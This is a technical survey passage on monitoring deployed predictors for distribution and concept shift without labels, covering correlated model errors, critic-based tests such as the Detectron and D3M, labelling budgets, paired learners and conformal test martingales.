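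The conclusion depends on the assumption. A hospital with A's label relationship but fewer high-marker patients could also have 60 in 400. If its doctors concluded that their hospital was like C, they would classify patients with a 60% risk as healthy.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when a trace is enough. They consider predictors that are linear in the recorded variables W. The recorded and unrecorded variables can shift in their averages or gain independent noise, while the equation that produces the outcome Y stays the same. The averages and covariances of W then reveal which predictor is best if two conditions hold:

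- Any two shifts in averages that change the average of W in the same way also change the average of Y in the same way.
- Any two additions of noise that change the covariance of W in the same way also change the covariance between W and Y in the same way.

The conditions require that shifts that look the same in the inputs have the same effect on the outcome, Y. They can fail when a cause of Y is unrecorded, and Zuo and Wang give a simple counterexample. In it, Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C2 is recorded but C1 is not. A third variable, X = C1 − C2 + noise, measures C1 indirectly. C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

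One model predicts C2 and does not use X. The other, trained in the original domain, predicts C2 + (C2 + X)/2. The table shows the effect of adding noise with a variance of 8 to either C1 or X.

| Domain | Variance of X | Mean squared gap between the models | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in C1 | 11 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Extra noise in X | 11 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

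The two noisy domains have the same distribution of inputs, so the models disagree by the same amount in both. But extra variation in C1 makes X more useful, since C1 also affects Y, while measurement noise makes X less useful. No method that uses only the inputs can choose the better model in both domains. If only measurement noise were possible, the variance of X would be enough to choose reliably, and the model without X would be better when the extra noise had a variance above 2.

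The trace seems to be stronger in some real datasets than in others. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each day as a domain. Choosing the variables for each day from that day's inputs lowered the mean squared error from 35.1 to 33.8, and letting all the coefficients vary lowered it to 30.4. When they predicted incomes in the US states and Puerto Rico, both methods reduced the error by less than 1%.

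The income data also show how a method can fail on a domain unlike any source. In one version, the more flexible method adjusted its coefficients based on simple summaries of each state's inputs. Alaska's summaries were far outside the range of the training states, and the method's error there was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression.

An organisation can test whether a domain's inputs indicate which model suits it by hiding the labels of one source domain, guessing the model from the inputs, and checking the guess against the labels. A good result supports the assumption for domains like those the organisation already has, but the assumption may still fail in a new domain.

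### Why agreement reassures too much

Agreement between models is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels and two models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases on which they agree. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that figure falls to 86%. Their disagreement rate also falls, from 32% to 16%, which halves the minimum error that disagreement proves, although the models are no more accurate.

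Source models often share training data, pretrained components or labelling software, so they can make the same mistakes. Some of the chest X-ray models agreed closely but performed badly. After a concept shift, source models can also share a more basic mistake, because they all learned relationships that no longer apply.

The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

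Random choice is a lenient baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model chose each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models still seemed to share confident mistakes, but a comparison with only 12 shared wrong answers was not statistically significant. Even if models agree only because a wrong answer is tempting, their agreement still falsely reassures anyone relying on it.

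Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They measured this with a variant of Cohen's kappa that calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with two options agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are independent. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. The measure requires the models' accuracy, so it cannot replace labels in a new domain.

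Correlation also limits the value of asking more models. If every pair of n estimates has an error correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models on rough numerical estimates. By this formula, 30 estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones. The paper names similar training text as one possible cause, along with features of the questions and errors in the answer key.

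The correlation between models varies widely. For models that judge which of two answers is better, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. An organisation should therefore measure the correlation for its own models and task.

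*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this high correlation comes from unpredictable events rather than shared misunderstandings. If an event with a 30% chance happens, even perfect forecasters, who all predicted 30%, have the same large error.

If every source domain were labelled with the same tool, such as a language model, the source models could learn its mistakes and agree about them. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled why pupils had failed in maths tutoring sessions. They agreed with each other more than two human raters did, but less well with the final human labels. Their majority label had a kappa of 0.57 with those labels, no better than the 0.60 of the best single model.

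A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

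Consensus can still be useful, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using it to check answers to reasoning problems. But the paper also describes cases in which all four of its models agreed and were wrong. In one, they all gave the heat of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models had calculated the same quantity as the key but shared a different convention for reporting it, so their agreement did not reveal the mismatch.

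## Monitors that train new models to disagree

An organisation with only one labelled source domain has no second source model to compare with its deployed predictor f. Another family of monitors therefore trains extra models, called critics, to agree with f on source data but disagree with it on unlabelled deployment inputs. If a critic can disagree with f on many deployment inputs and stay accurate on the source data, the source data do not determine the correct predictions for those inputs.

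Critics disagree because their training rewards it, and all their labels come from one hospital. Their disagreement therefore has a different meaning from disagreement between two hospitals' source models, which is a by-product of learning from different labels.

Suppose a clinic's patients have marker values from 0 to 10, but none between 4 and 6. Everyone below 4 is well and everyone above 6 is ill. The deployed model f predicts illness above 5, but any cutoff from 4 to 6 fits the records perfectly. At a new hospital, 30% of patients have values between 4 and 5, and the rest have values seen at the clinic. A critic with a cutoff of 4 fits the clinic's records and disagrees with f on that 30%. Any critic that fits the records must agree with f on the other 70%, even if the new hospital labels all of those patients the opposite way.

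### The Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron:

1. Train f on labelled source data, and set some source data aside.
2. Train a copy of f, the critic, on source cases and deployment inputs together. Source cases get the ordinary log loss with their true labels, and deployment inputs get a disagreement loss.
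3. Stop when the critic's accuracy on held-out source cases has fallen by more than 5 percentage points, or after a fixed number of passes through the data.
4. Remove the deployment inputs that the critic now contradicts, and train another critic on the rest. After at most five critics, record φ, the share of inputs that at least one of them contradicts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 random sets of unseen source inputs, each as large as the deployment set.
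6. Raise an alarm if φ for the deployment inputs is above the 95th percentile of the 100 source values.

With N classes, the disagreement loss at input x is

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ ln g_c(x),

where g_c(x) is the critic's probability for class c and the sum runs over every class except the one f predicts. With two classes, this is the log loss with f's label flipped. With more, it is lowest when the critic gives f's label no probability and divides the rest evenly.

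The disagreement loss has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of deployment inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues justify this weight by noting that if one correct source label counts as 1, contradicting f on all m inputs counts as m/(m + 1), which is slightly less. The gain from disagreement should therefore never outweigh the loss from the critic mislabeling a source example.

Step 5 serves the same purpose as the within-domain baseline. A flexible network can learn to contradict another model on almost any input, and critics that Ginsberg and colleagues trained for too long did so on nearly all inputs from both domains. The signal is therefore how much easier it is to contradict the model on deployment inputs than on new source inputs.

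A variant compares the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which measures how uncertain the models are as a group. The table shows the share of shifted sets that each version detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of photographs made to resemble the source dataset, CIFAR-10. The other two shifts are between hospitals.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Tissue slides, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
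|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Best of seven other methods | 33% | 74% | 42% | 89% | 15% | 98% |

The Detectron's advantage was largest on the tissue slides, where ten unlabelled images were nearly always enough to detect the shift. On the photographs, the critics also tended to disagree with f's wrong predictions first, so accuracy on the inputs that all the models still agreed about rose as Ginsberg and colleagues added critics.

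The test assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without deployment labels, so under their theorem, excess disagreement implies only that the inputs differ.

The Detectron can also miss unfamiliar inputs if the models are too simple. In the clinic example, every cutoff that fits the records classifies a patient with a marker of 20 as ill, although no recorded patient had a marker near that value. No critic could disagree with f on that patient, so the Detectron would raise no alarm.

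### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to estimate how bad f's error rate could be. They define the disagreement discrepancy of f and a critic g as

Δ(f, g) = (share of deployment inputs on which they disagree) − (share of source inputs on which they disagree).

Suppose one function y* gives the correct label in both domains. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with y*, so

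deployment error(f) = source error(f) + Δ(f, y*).

Nobody knows y* on the deployment inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg search for a critic with as large a discrepancy as possible. They then assume that Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), meaning that the truth is no worse for f than the critic they found. It follows that, apart from sampling error,

deployment error(f) ≤ source error(f) + Δ(f, g).

In the clinic example, f makes no errors on the source and the largest discrepancy is 0.3, so the bound is 30%. The bound holds if the new hospital's labels also follow a cutoff between 4 and 6. If the hospital labels the familiar 70% the opposite way, the bound is still 30% but the true error is at least 70%.

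The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption, and Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the two are equivalent up to sampling terms. They defend the assumption by arguing that real labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. If f has low error under every reasonably simple labeling function that fits the source labels, then it is more likely that f has low error than that the true labeling function is very complicated. This argument is plausible for photographs of new objects, but it does not support the assumption when a hospital changes its definition of a disease, because the new definition need not agree with the source labels.

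The evidence comes from 11 image benchmarks. The critics were linear functions of either all the features in f's network or only its final outputs. The table compares them with COT, one of the more accurate earlier methods for estimating error without labels. A bound is valid if the true error does not exceed it.

| Method | Mean gap from true error, ordinary features | Valid | Mean gap, domain-adversarial features | Valid |
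|---|---|---|---|---|
| COT | 6.9 points | 26% | 8.1 points | 18% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on final outputs | 15.0 points | 99% | 9.4 points | 75% |

The bounds are cautious, partly because they include an allowance for sampling error. For some shifts, which had only 68 test images, this allowance alone is at least 18 percentage points.

The fall to 75% occurs because domain-adversarial training penalises a network for features that distinguish source from deployment inputs. A critic that uses the resulting features has little information to separate the domains, so it cannot agree with f in one and disagree with it in the other. Its discrepancy is therefore small even when f performs badly. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption.

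### Discounting the shared inputs

Source and deployment inputs often overlap. For an input that occurs in both domains, one part of the critic's training loss rewards agreement with f and the other rewards disagreement. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reports that the resulting critics disagree with f more than necessary on shared inputs, which makes the error bound too pessimistic.

The remedy is to train a domain classifier and multiply the disagreement loss for each deployment input by the probability that it comes from the deployment domain. Inputs that look like source data then contribute little to the loss. Across several datasets and training methods, this weighting gave tighter bounds that remained reliable.

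The method assumes that, among shared inputs, f's errors make up no larger a share of deployment cases than of source cases. This assumption can fail under pure covariate shift, if the shared inputs that f gets wrong are more common in deployment. It also fails if the correct label for a shared input has changed. Mishra and Liu start from a general bound that includes λ, the joint error term from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but they set λ to zero by assuming one labelling function for both domains, which rules out concept shift.

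A comparison of source models does the opposite and gives shared inputs the most weight.

### The usual losses train the wrong critic

Disagreement is a count, which gradient-based training cannot maximise directly, so all these methods use smooth substitutes. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the substitutes used by the Detectron, Rosenfeld and Garg, and Mishra and Liu are not Bayes consistent, meaning that minimising them can fail to maximise the true discrepancy even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics.

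If f is right on the source, the true discrepancy is largest when the critic contradicts f on every input that is more common in deployment than in the source. But with the Detectron's loss and equal weight on both domains, the best critic does not always do this. For an input that is r times as common in deployment, it gives f's label a probability of 1/(1 + r) and divides the rest equally among the other N − 1 labels. Another label becomes the most probable only when r is above N − 1, so with ten classes the critic still agrees with f about an input that is eight times as common in deployment.

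The same calculation for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, as Marchant and colleagues write it, gives a threshold of 2(N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 with ten classes. With two classes, both thresholds are 1 and the problem disappears.

If a critic agrees too readily, the measured discrepancy is too small and the resulting error bound may be too low. Marchant and colleagues designed a new disagreement loss to use with the usual log loss on source data, and proved that the combination is consistent. Their loss produced a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. It also made the test for harmful covariate shift more powerful. Their analysis still assumes that both domains share one labelling function, so a better critic does not extend the method to concept shift.

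### D3M: monitoring without retraining

The Detectron needs the source training data at hand and trains new critics for every batch it checks. This is expensive for large models and awkward when the data are private. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the training of critics with random sampling. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

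1. **Train.** Fit a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of one fixed output. The average prediction is the deployed predictor.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out source inputs, draw many random sets of predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. Repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for a batch of deployment inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of the source values.

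Samples that differed only in the last layer mostly agreed with each other, so Nguyen and colleagues flattened the predicted probabilities and drew each label at random from them. The expected disagreement at an input is then one minus the flattened probability that the drawn label matches the average prediction. As a result, D3M behaves much like a monitor of the model's confidence.

With 50 inputs, D3M detected 74% of shifts on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on the tissue slides and 69% on the heart data. The Detectron's disagreement version detected 83%, 96% and 82%. The comparison gives D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it 10% false alarms, while the Detectron's figures match those in its original paper, which allowed 5%. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart data.

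False alarm results were better in a test on hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the shift.

The D3M paper defines deterioration as a higher error rate in deployment than in training, which allows the correct labels to change. But as a proxy, D3M tracks whether some model that is accurate on the source disagrees with f more often in deployment. The proof that the two are equivalent assumes that the labelling function stays the same and that the inputs do not shift too far relative to the rise in disagreement.

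### Permuting the labels

An experiment with CALD, a newer method in this family, shows the consequence of that assumption. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) designed CALD for prior-fitted networks (PFNs) in *When to Trust a PFN*. These models for tabular data learn from millions of synthetic tables, then use a new labelled table as context to predict labels for further rows without more training.

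CALD briefly trains the last part of the network to be accurate on a small labelled source set, the anchor, and to disagree with its own earlier predictions on a new batch. It then measures the loss on the anchor. If the batch resembles the source, the two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions there without harming those on the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

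On six of seven shifts that substantially reduced accuracy, the better of two PFNs with CALD raised the alarm at least 99% of the time. But it also raised alarms about harmless changes. On bank marketing data, accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, yet both PFNs raised the alarm at least 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that CALD responds to any large change in the mix of inputs, while accuracy falls only if the new mix contains more of the kinds of inputs the model gets wrong.

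They then tested two artificial shifts on ten datasets with one of the PFNs, TabPFN. For concept shift, they swapped the class labels of the test batch and left the inputs unchanged. For label shift, they changed the share of each class. The table gives CALD's AUC for distinguishing shifted batches from source batches, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Swapped labels | Change in accuracy after swapping |
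|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98 points |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −91 points |
| Bank marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −83 points |
| Adult income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −65 points |
| Heart disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −52 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, swapping the labels changed the AUC by at most 0.03, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. This follows from the two-worlds argument, since CALD never uses the batch's true labels. The AUC changed more on the tenth dataset, Covertype, but this is consistent with the argument because the sampling procedure also changed the inputs slightly, and CALD detected that change.

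Label shift was easy to detect on seven datasets because it changed the input distribution, P(X). On the bank data, the inputs look similar in both classes, so even a large change in class proportions hardly altered P(X).

### Streaming tree ensembles

Disagreement can also fail because of the type of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tests it on streams, where data arrive continuously and the model keeps learning. The paper compares ensembles of 100 incremental decision trees, which add splits as data come in, with ensembles of small neural networks.

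For each batch, the method takes two consecutive windows of inputs, labels them with the ensemble's own predictions, and flips those labels. It trains one copy of the ensemble on each window, measures how often each pair of members disagrees, and tests whether the two copies have the same distribution of disagreement rates.

Each artificial stream had 90,000 cases and five changes. For five streams with abrupt changes, the table shows the average number of cases before detection, with the number of false alarms in brackets. The Page-Hinkley detector tracks the model's errors and so needs labels, while IBDD uses only inputs.

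| Detector | SEA0 | SEA1 | SEA2 | Hyperplane 0 | Hyperplane 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, trees | 2,025 (0) | 1,775 (6) | 2,275 (5) | 1,400 (17) | 2,000 (18) |
| Disagreement, neural networks | 365 (1) | 980 (0) | 1,620 (1) | 685 (1) | 490 (0) |
| Page-Hinkley | 249 (1) | 144 (0) | 184 (1) | 152 (7) | 170 (8) |
| IBDD | 86 (113) | 57 (100) | 61 (90) | 64 (108) | 64 (108) |

With trees, the disagreement monitor was much slower than Page-Hinkley on all five streams and raised more false alarms on four. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to the rigidity of incremental trees. An incremental tree changes mainly by adding splits, which it cannot easily undo, so its response to a short window depends heavily on its earlier growth, whereas a neural network can adjust all its weights after a few flipped labels. They did not test this explanation separately, and it would not apply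 to all trees, since the Detectron worked well with boosted trees on the heart data.

The neural networks' better results do not show that disagreement can reveal a new concept without labels. The SEA streams do change by moving the boundary between classes, but the method trains the ensemble harder when its current error is high, and calculating that error requires labels. The scoring was also generous, because any alarm within 7,500 cases of an abrupt change counted as correct. These windows cover 42% of each stream, so even random alarms would often have counted.

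### Which alarms bear on concept shift

An alarm means that the deployment inputs differ from the source inputs in a way that affects this type of model. How relevant the alarm is to concept shift depends on which inputs the critics and f disagree on.

If those inputs are absent from the source, as in the gap between 4 and 6, the alarm is not evidence for or against concept shift, because the source has no P(Y|X) there. The predictor may well be wrong on those inputs, but the cause would be missing data.

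If the inputs are familiar but their proportions have changed, the alarm could come from concept shift, as at hospital C, or from covariate shift alone. Telling them apart requires labels or outside knowledge.

The absence of an alarm is no evidence against concept shift. Hospital D has the same mix of inputs as hospital A, so a Detectron trained at A would raise an alarm at D only about 5% of the time, which is its usual false alarm rate.

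Critics can still help an organisation that has several source domains. Suppose A's and D's models disagree about a common type of patient. If critics trained on A's data cannot contradict A's model about these patients, and critics trained on D's data cannot contradict D's, a shortage of data at either hospital is unlikely to explain the disagreement. It becomes more plausible that the label relationship differs between the two hospitals, and these patients are good candidates for labelling at a new hospital. This check only works if the critics are flexible enough to have found an alternative.

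## Using a few deployment labels where the source models disagree

A hospital that can afford only a few confirmed diagnoses has to choose which patients to spend them on. If it wants to know which of two known concepts applies, it should choose patients about whom the source models disagree. A label y for a patient with input x multiplies the odds of A's concept against D's by the likelihood ratio

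p_A(y|x) / p_D(y|x).

Where both models give the label the same probability, this ratio is 1 and the label does not help to answer the question.

### Ten labels for disputed inputs

Suppose two models with two possible labels disagree on 5% of inputs, and the model with the right concept is correct on 90% of those. The other is then right on 10%. Each label that matches f_A multiplies the odds of its concept by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each label that matches f_B divides them by 9. If ten labels split 8 to 2 in favour of f_A, the likelihood ratio is

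(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁶ = 531,441.

A random sample would need about 200 labels to include ten inputs where the source models disagree. FedDrift's clients need that many because they choose the model with the lowest loss on all their new data.

An experiment in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of labelling randomly chosen questions. The system updates a language model only if the new version does significantly better on 80 labelled test questions. The significance test ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. In all three runs with the larger of the two main models, the system rejected an update that had raised accuracy on financial news by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 questions were too few to confirm the gain.

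The ratio of 9⁶ depends heavily on the right model being correct on 90% of disputed inputs. At 60%, the same split would give a ratio of only 1.5⁶, or about 11. An organisation can estimate this percentage by testing each source model on disputed inputs from the domain it was trained on.

The ratio also compares only two explanations. If neither concept applied and each model were right half the time, a split of 8 to 2 would be only 4.4 times less likely than under f_A's concept. The ten labels practically rule out f_B's concept, but they don't rule out the possibility that neither concept applies.

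The hospital doesn't have to fix the number of labels in advance. If f_B's concept holds, the chance that the ratio in favour of f_A ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). With a threshold of 100, the hospital could stop as soon as one model led by three labels, since 9³ = 729. That would take about four labels on average.

Labels can also be informative where the models predict the same label with different probabilities. Hospital A's model gives low-marker patients a 6.7% risk and hospital D's gives them a 20% risk, so both predict that these patients are well. To reach odds of about 20 to 1 between these two concepts, the deployment hospital would typically need 8 or 9 labels from high-marker patients, 31 to 42 from low-marker patients, or about 20 from a random sample.

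Choosing patients by their inputs does not bias the ratio, because each model's probability is conditional on the input. But the hospital should draw at random from the disputed patients and obtain a label for every patient it draws. Liu and colleagues used their 250 targeted labels for a different purpose, retraining the model.

### A random audit for the agreed inputs

Labels for disputed patients reveal nothing about a change that affects patients on whom all the models agree. A random audit covers these patients too. If n random labels contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate e comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05:

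e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A hundred labels without an error therefore limit the error rate to about 3%, and 300 limit it to 1%.

Real audits usually find some errors, and the bound then rises quickly. It is 4.7% with one error in 100 labels and 10.2% with five. Saeed and colleagues met this problem when they let a model abstain from uncertain questions and tried to certify, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% on the rest. With 60 to 350 answered questions, certification required an observed error rate below about 2% to 3%. Their full method failed to certify any threshold in five of six runs, so the model answered nothing in those runs.

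An audit can also show that no known concept fits. Suppose an organisation has source models only from hospitals A and B and deploys A's model at D. The two models agree about every patient, so there are no disputed cases to label. Both models' probabilities imply that A's model should be wrong for 15% of D's patients, but it is wrong for 35%. An audit of 100 patients would therefore find about 35 errors instead of about 15, which neither known concept explains.

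The right baseline for a model's error rate on new patients is the rate its own probabilities imply for them, not its error rate in its source domain. A's rule makes more mistakes at B than at A, but its probabilities imply exactly this increase. The comparison also requires that the model's probabilities be accurate in its source domain and that the new inputs resemble its training data.

Labels on disputed inputs can give a similar warning. In the example with ten labels, a 5-to-5 split would occur only 0.15% of the time if either known concept applied.

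### Dividing a small budget

Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, also divide their labels between suspicious inputs and a wider search. Their method, PASS, looks for changes in P(Y|X) that affect only part of the input space:

1. Spend part of the budget near past errors. Choose an earlier labelled case with a probability proportional to its squared error, and request a label for an input close to it.
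2. Spend the rest on neglected regions. Divide the input space into cells, and favour cells that have gone longest without a label.
3. Update one or two moving averages that give recent labels more weight. One follows the largest errors and the other the spread of the errors.
4. Raise an alarm if either average exceeds its limit.

Pyeon and colleagues report better detection with fewer labels on simulated data and UK electricity prices. PASS needs only one model, but it has to find errors before it can focus its sampling on them. Disagreement among several source models can flag suspicious inputs before the first deployment label arrives. PASS also samples some regions more than others, so the raw error rate in its sample does not estimate the overall error rate, whereas the rate from a random audit would.

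The labelling budget can also vary over time. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) describes a system that recognises devices from their network traffic. The system requests more labels in periods when a label-free detector flags more cases. This reduced labelling from 0.1% to 0.083% of the data, while the F1 score fell only from 0.897 to 0.893. But the rule is risky if the main worry is concept shift. Where the inputs look normal, as at hospital D, it would request few labels just when they were needed. Auditing a fixed minimum number of cases in each period would avoid this.

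### Paired learners

In a stream of labelled cases, the recent past can serve as a second source domain. Bach and Maloof (2008), in *Paired learners for concept drift*, compare a stable learner, which learns from all cases so far, with a reactive learner, which learns only from a recent window. The stable learner makes the predictions because it has more data. Lobo, Del Ser and Herrera (2020), in *LUNAR*, give the procedure for a window of W cases and a threshold θ:

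1. Let both learners predict the label of the next case, then obtain the true label.
2. Record a 1 if the stable learner was wrong and the reactive learner right, and a 0 otherwise. Keep the last W records.
3. If the share of 1s exceeds θ, replace the stable learner with a copy of the reactive one and reset the records to 0.
4. Train the stable learner on the new case, and retrain the reactive learner on the last W cases.

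Bach and Maloof tested the method on two artificial problems and on meeting scheduling, electricity prediction and malware detection. It did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory.

The procedure sets no limit on false alarms. Suppose the concept never changes, the stable learner is wrong 10% of the time and the reactive learner 15%, and their mistakes are independent. The reactive learner is right and the stable learner wrong in 8.5% of cases. With W = 25 and θ = 0.2, the share of 1s is above the threshold about 1.6% of the time by chance, so a long stream will almost certainly produce a false alarm. Subtracting the share of cases where only the stable learner is right would help, because the difference is the stable learner's excess 0–1 loss. *DriftSurf* (2020) instead adds a trial period and switches models only if the reactive one does better during it.

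A short window adapts quickly but gives the reactive learner little data. Lobo and colleagues used windows of 25 cases for abrupt changes and 100 for gradual ones. Bach and Maloof's later method, in *A Bayesian Approach to Concept Drift*, trains models on successive blocks of data instead of using a single fixed window. It uses the models' predictions to update a probability for each possible time of the latest change.

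Many other detectors track only one model's errors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes EDDM, which measures the number of cases between errors. EDDM adds twice the standard deviation of this number to its average, and raises an alarm when the sum falls below 90% of its highest value so far. If a hospital's patients changed from A's mix to B's, the sum would fall to about 74% of its highest value once the measurements reflected the new patients. EDDM would then raise an alarm even though A's rule was still the best one.

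### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

Conformal test martingales do limit false alarms. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use one as follows:

1. Train a predictor on part of the labelled source data and set the rest aside.
2. Give each set-aside case, and then each new case, a score such as y − ŷ, the label minus the prediction.
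3. Convert each score into a p-value p, its rank among all scores so far on a scale from 0 to 1. Break ties at random.
4. Divide a starting capital of 1 equally among three bets, with ε = −1, 0 and 1. After each case, multiply each bet's capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Before each case, pool 1% of the capital and share it equally among the bets.
5. Raise an alarm when the total capital reaches 100.

If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%. This holds for any predictor and any distribution of the data. Detection takes some time, though. Even if every new case scored higher than all before it, the capital would take about 15 labels to grow from 1 to 100.

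Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine ratings. They used 1,000 white wines for training and 1,000 for calibration, then switched to red wines.

| Score | Median number of red wines before the alarm |
|---|---|
| y − ŷ, neural network | 55 |
| y − ŷ, random forest | 70 |
| size of the error only, random forest | 222 |
| distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |

The fastest score does not use the ratings, so it detects only changes in the inputs. Exchangeability is a property of the joint distribution, so an alarm from any of these scores does not by itself establish concept shift.

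Long periods without change cause another problem, because the capital shrinks during them. In simulations its median after a million cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, far too low to recover soon after a change. The CUSUM version therefore raises an alarm when the capital has grown c-fold since its lowest point. It guarantees instead that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases, though a false alarm may still come early.

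Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay of the original method can grow in proportion to T, the number of cases before the change. Their solution is to start a new martingale at every case and add them up, with weights that sum to at most 1. This keeps the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a learned score, the delay is about

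ln T / KL(P₁ ‖ P₀),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions before and after the change. They prove that, for late changes, no method with the same guarantee can do substantially better. In one simulation the original method took about 350 times as long to detect the latest change.

For a switch from A's concept to D's after 10,000 patients, the formula gives about 59 labels. If the hospital monitored only high-marker patients from the start, it would need about 23. Source models can also supply the score. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions preserves all the information about the change. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, this ratio is p_D(y|x)/p_A(y|x). Using it as the score doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee, even if D's model is poor.

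### Changes within each label

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, ranks each case only against earlier cases with the same label. A change in the share of each label does not affect these ranks, so the test responds only to a change in P(X|Y), which Vovk calls concept shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also suggests testing within each class, because standard two-sample tests cannot test P(Y|X) directly. But the two conditional distributions can change separately:

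| Compared with hospital A | P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) |
|---|---|---|
| B | same | different |
| C | different | same |
| D | different | different |

A test within each label would raise an alarm at B, where A's rule is still right, and miss the change at C. If the input takes only a few distinct values, the hospital can instead rank each label against those of earlier patients with the same marker, which tests P(Y|X) directly. With many input variables, exact matches are rare, and the test again needs assumptions about similar inputs.

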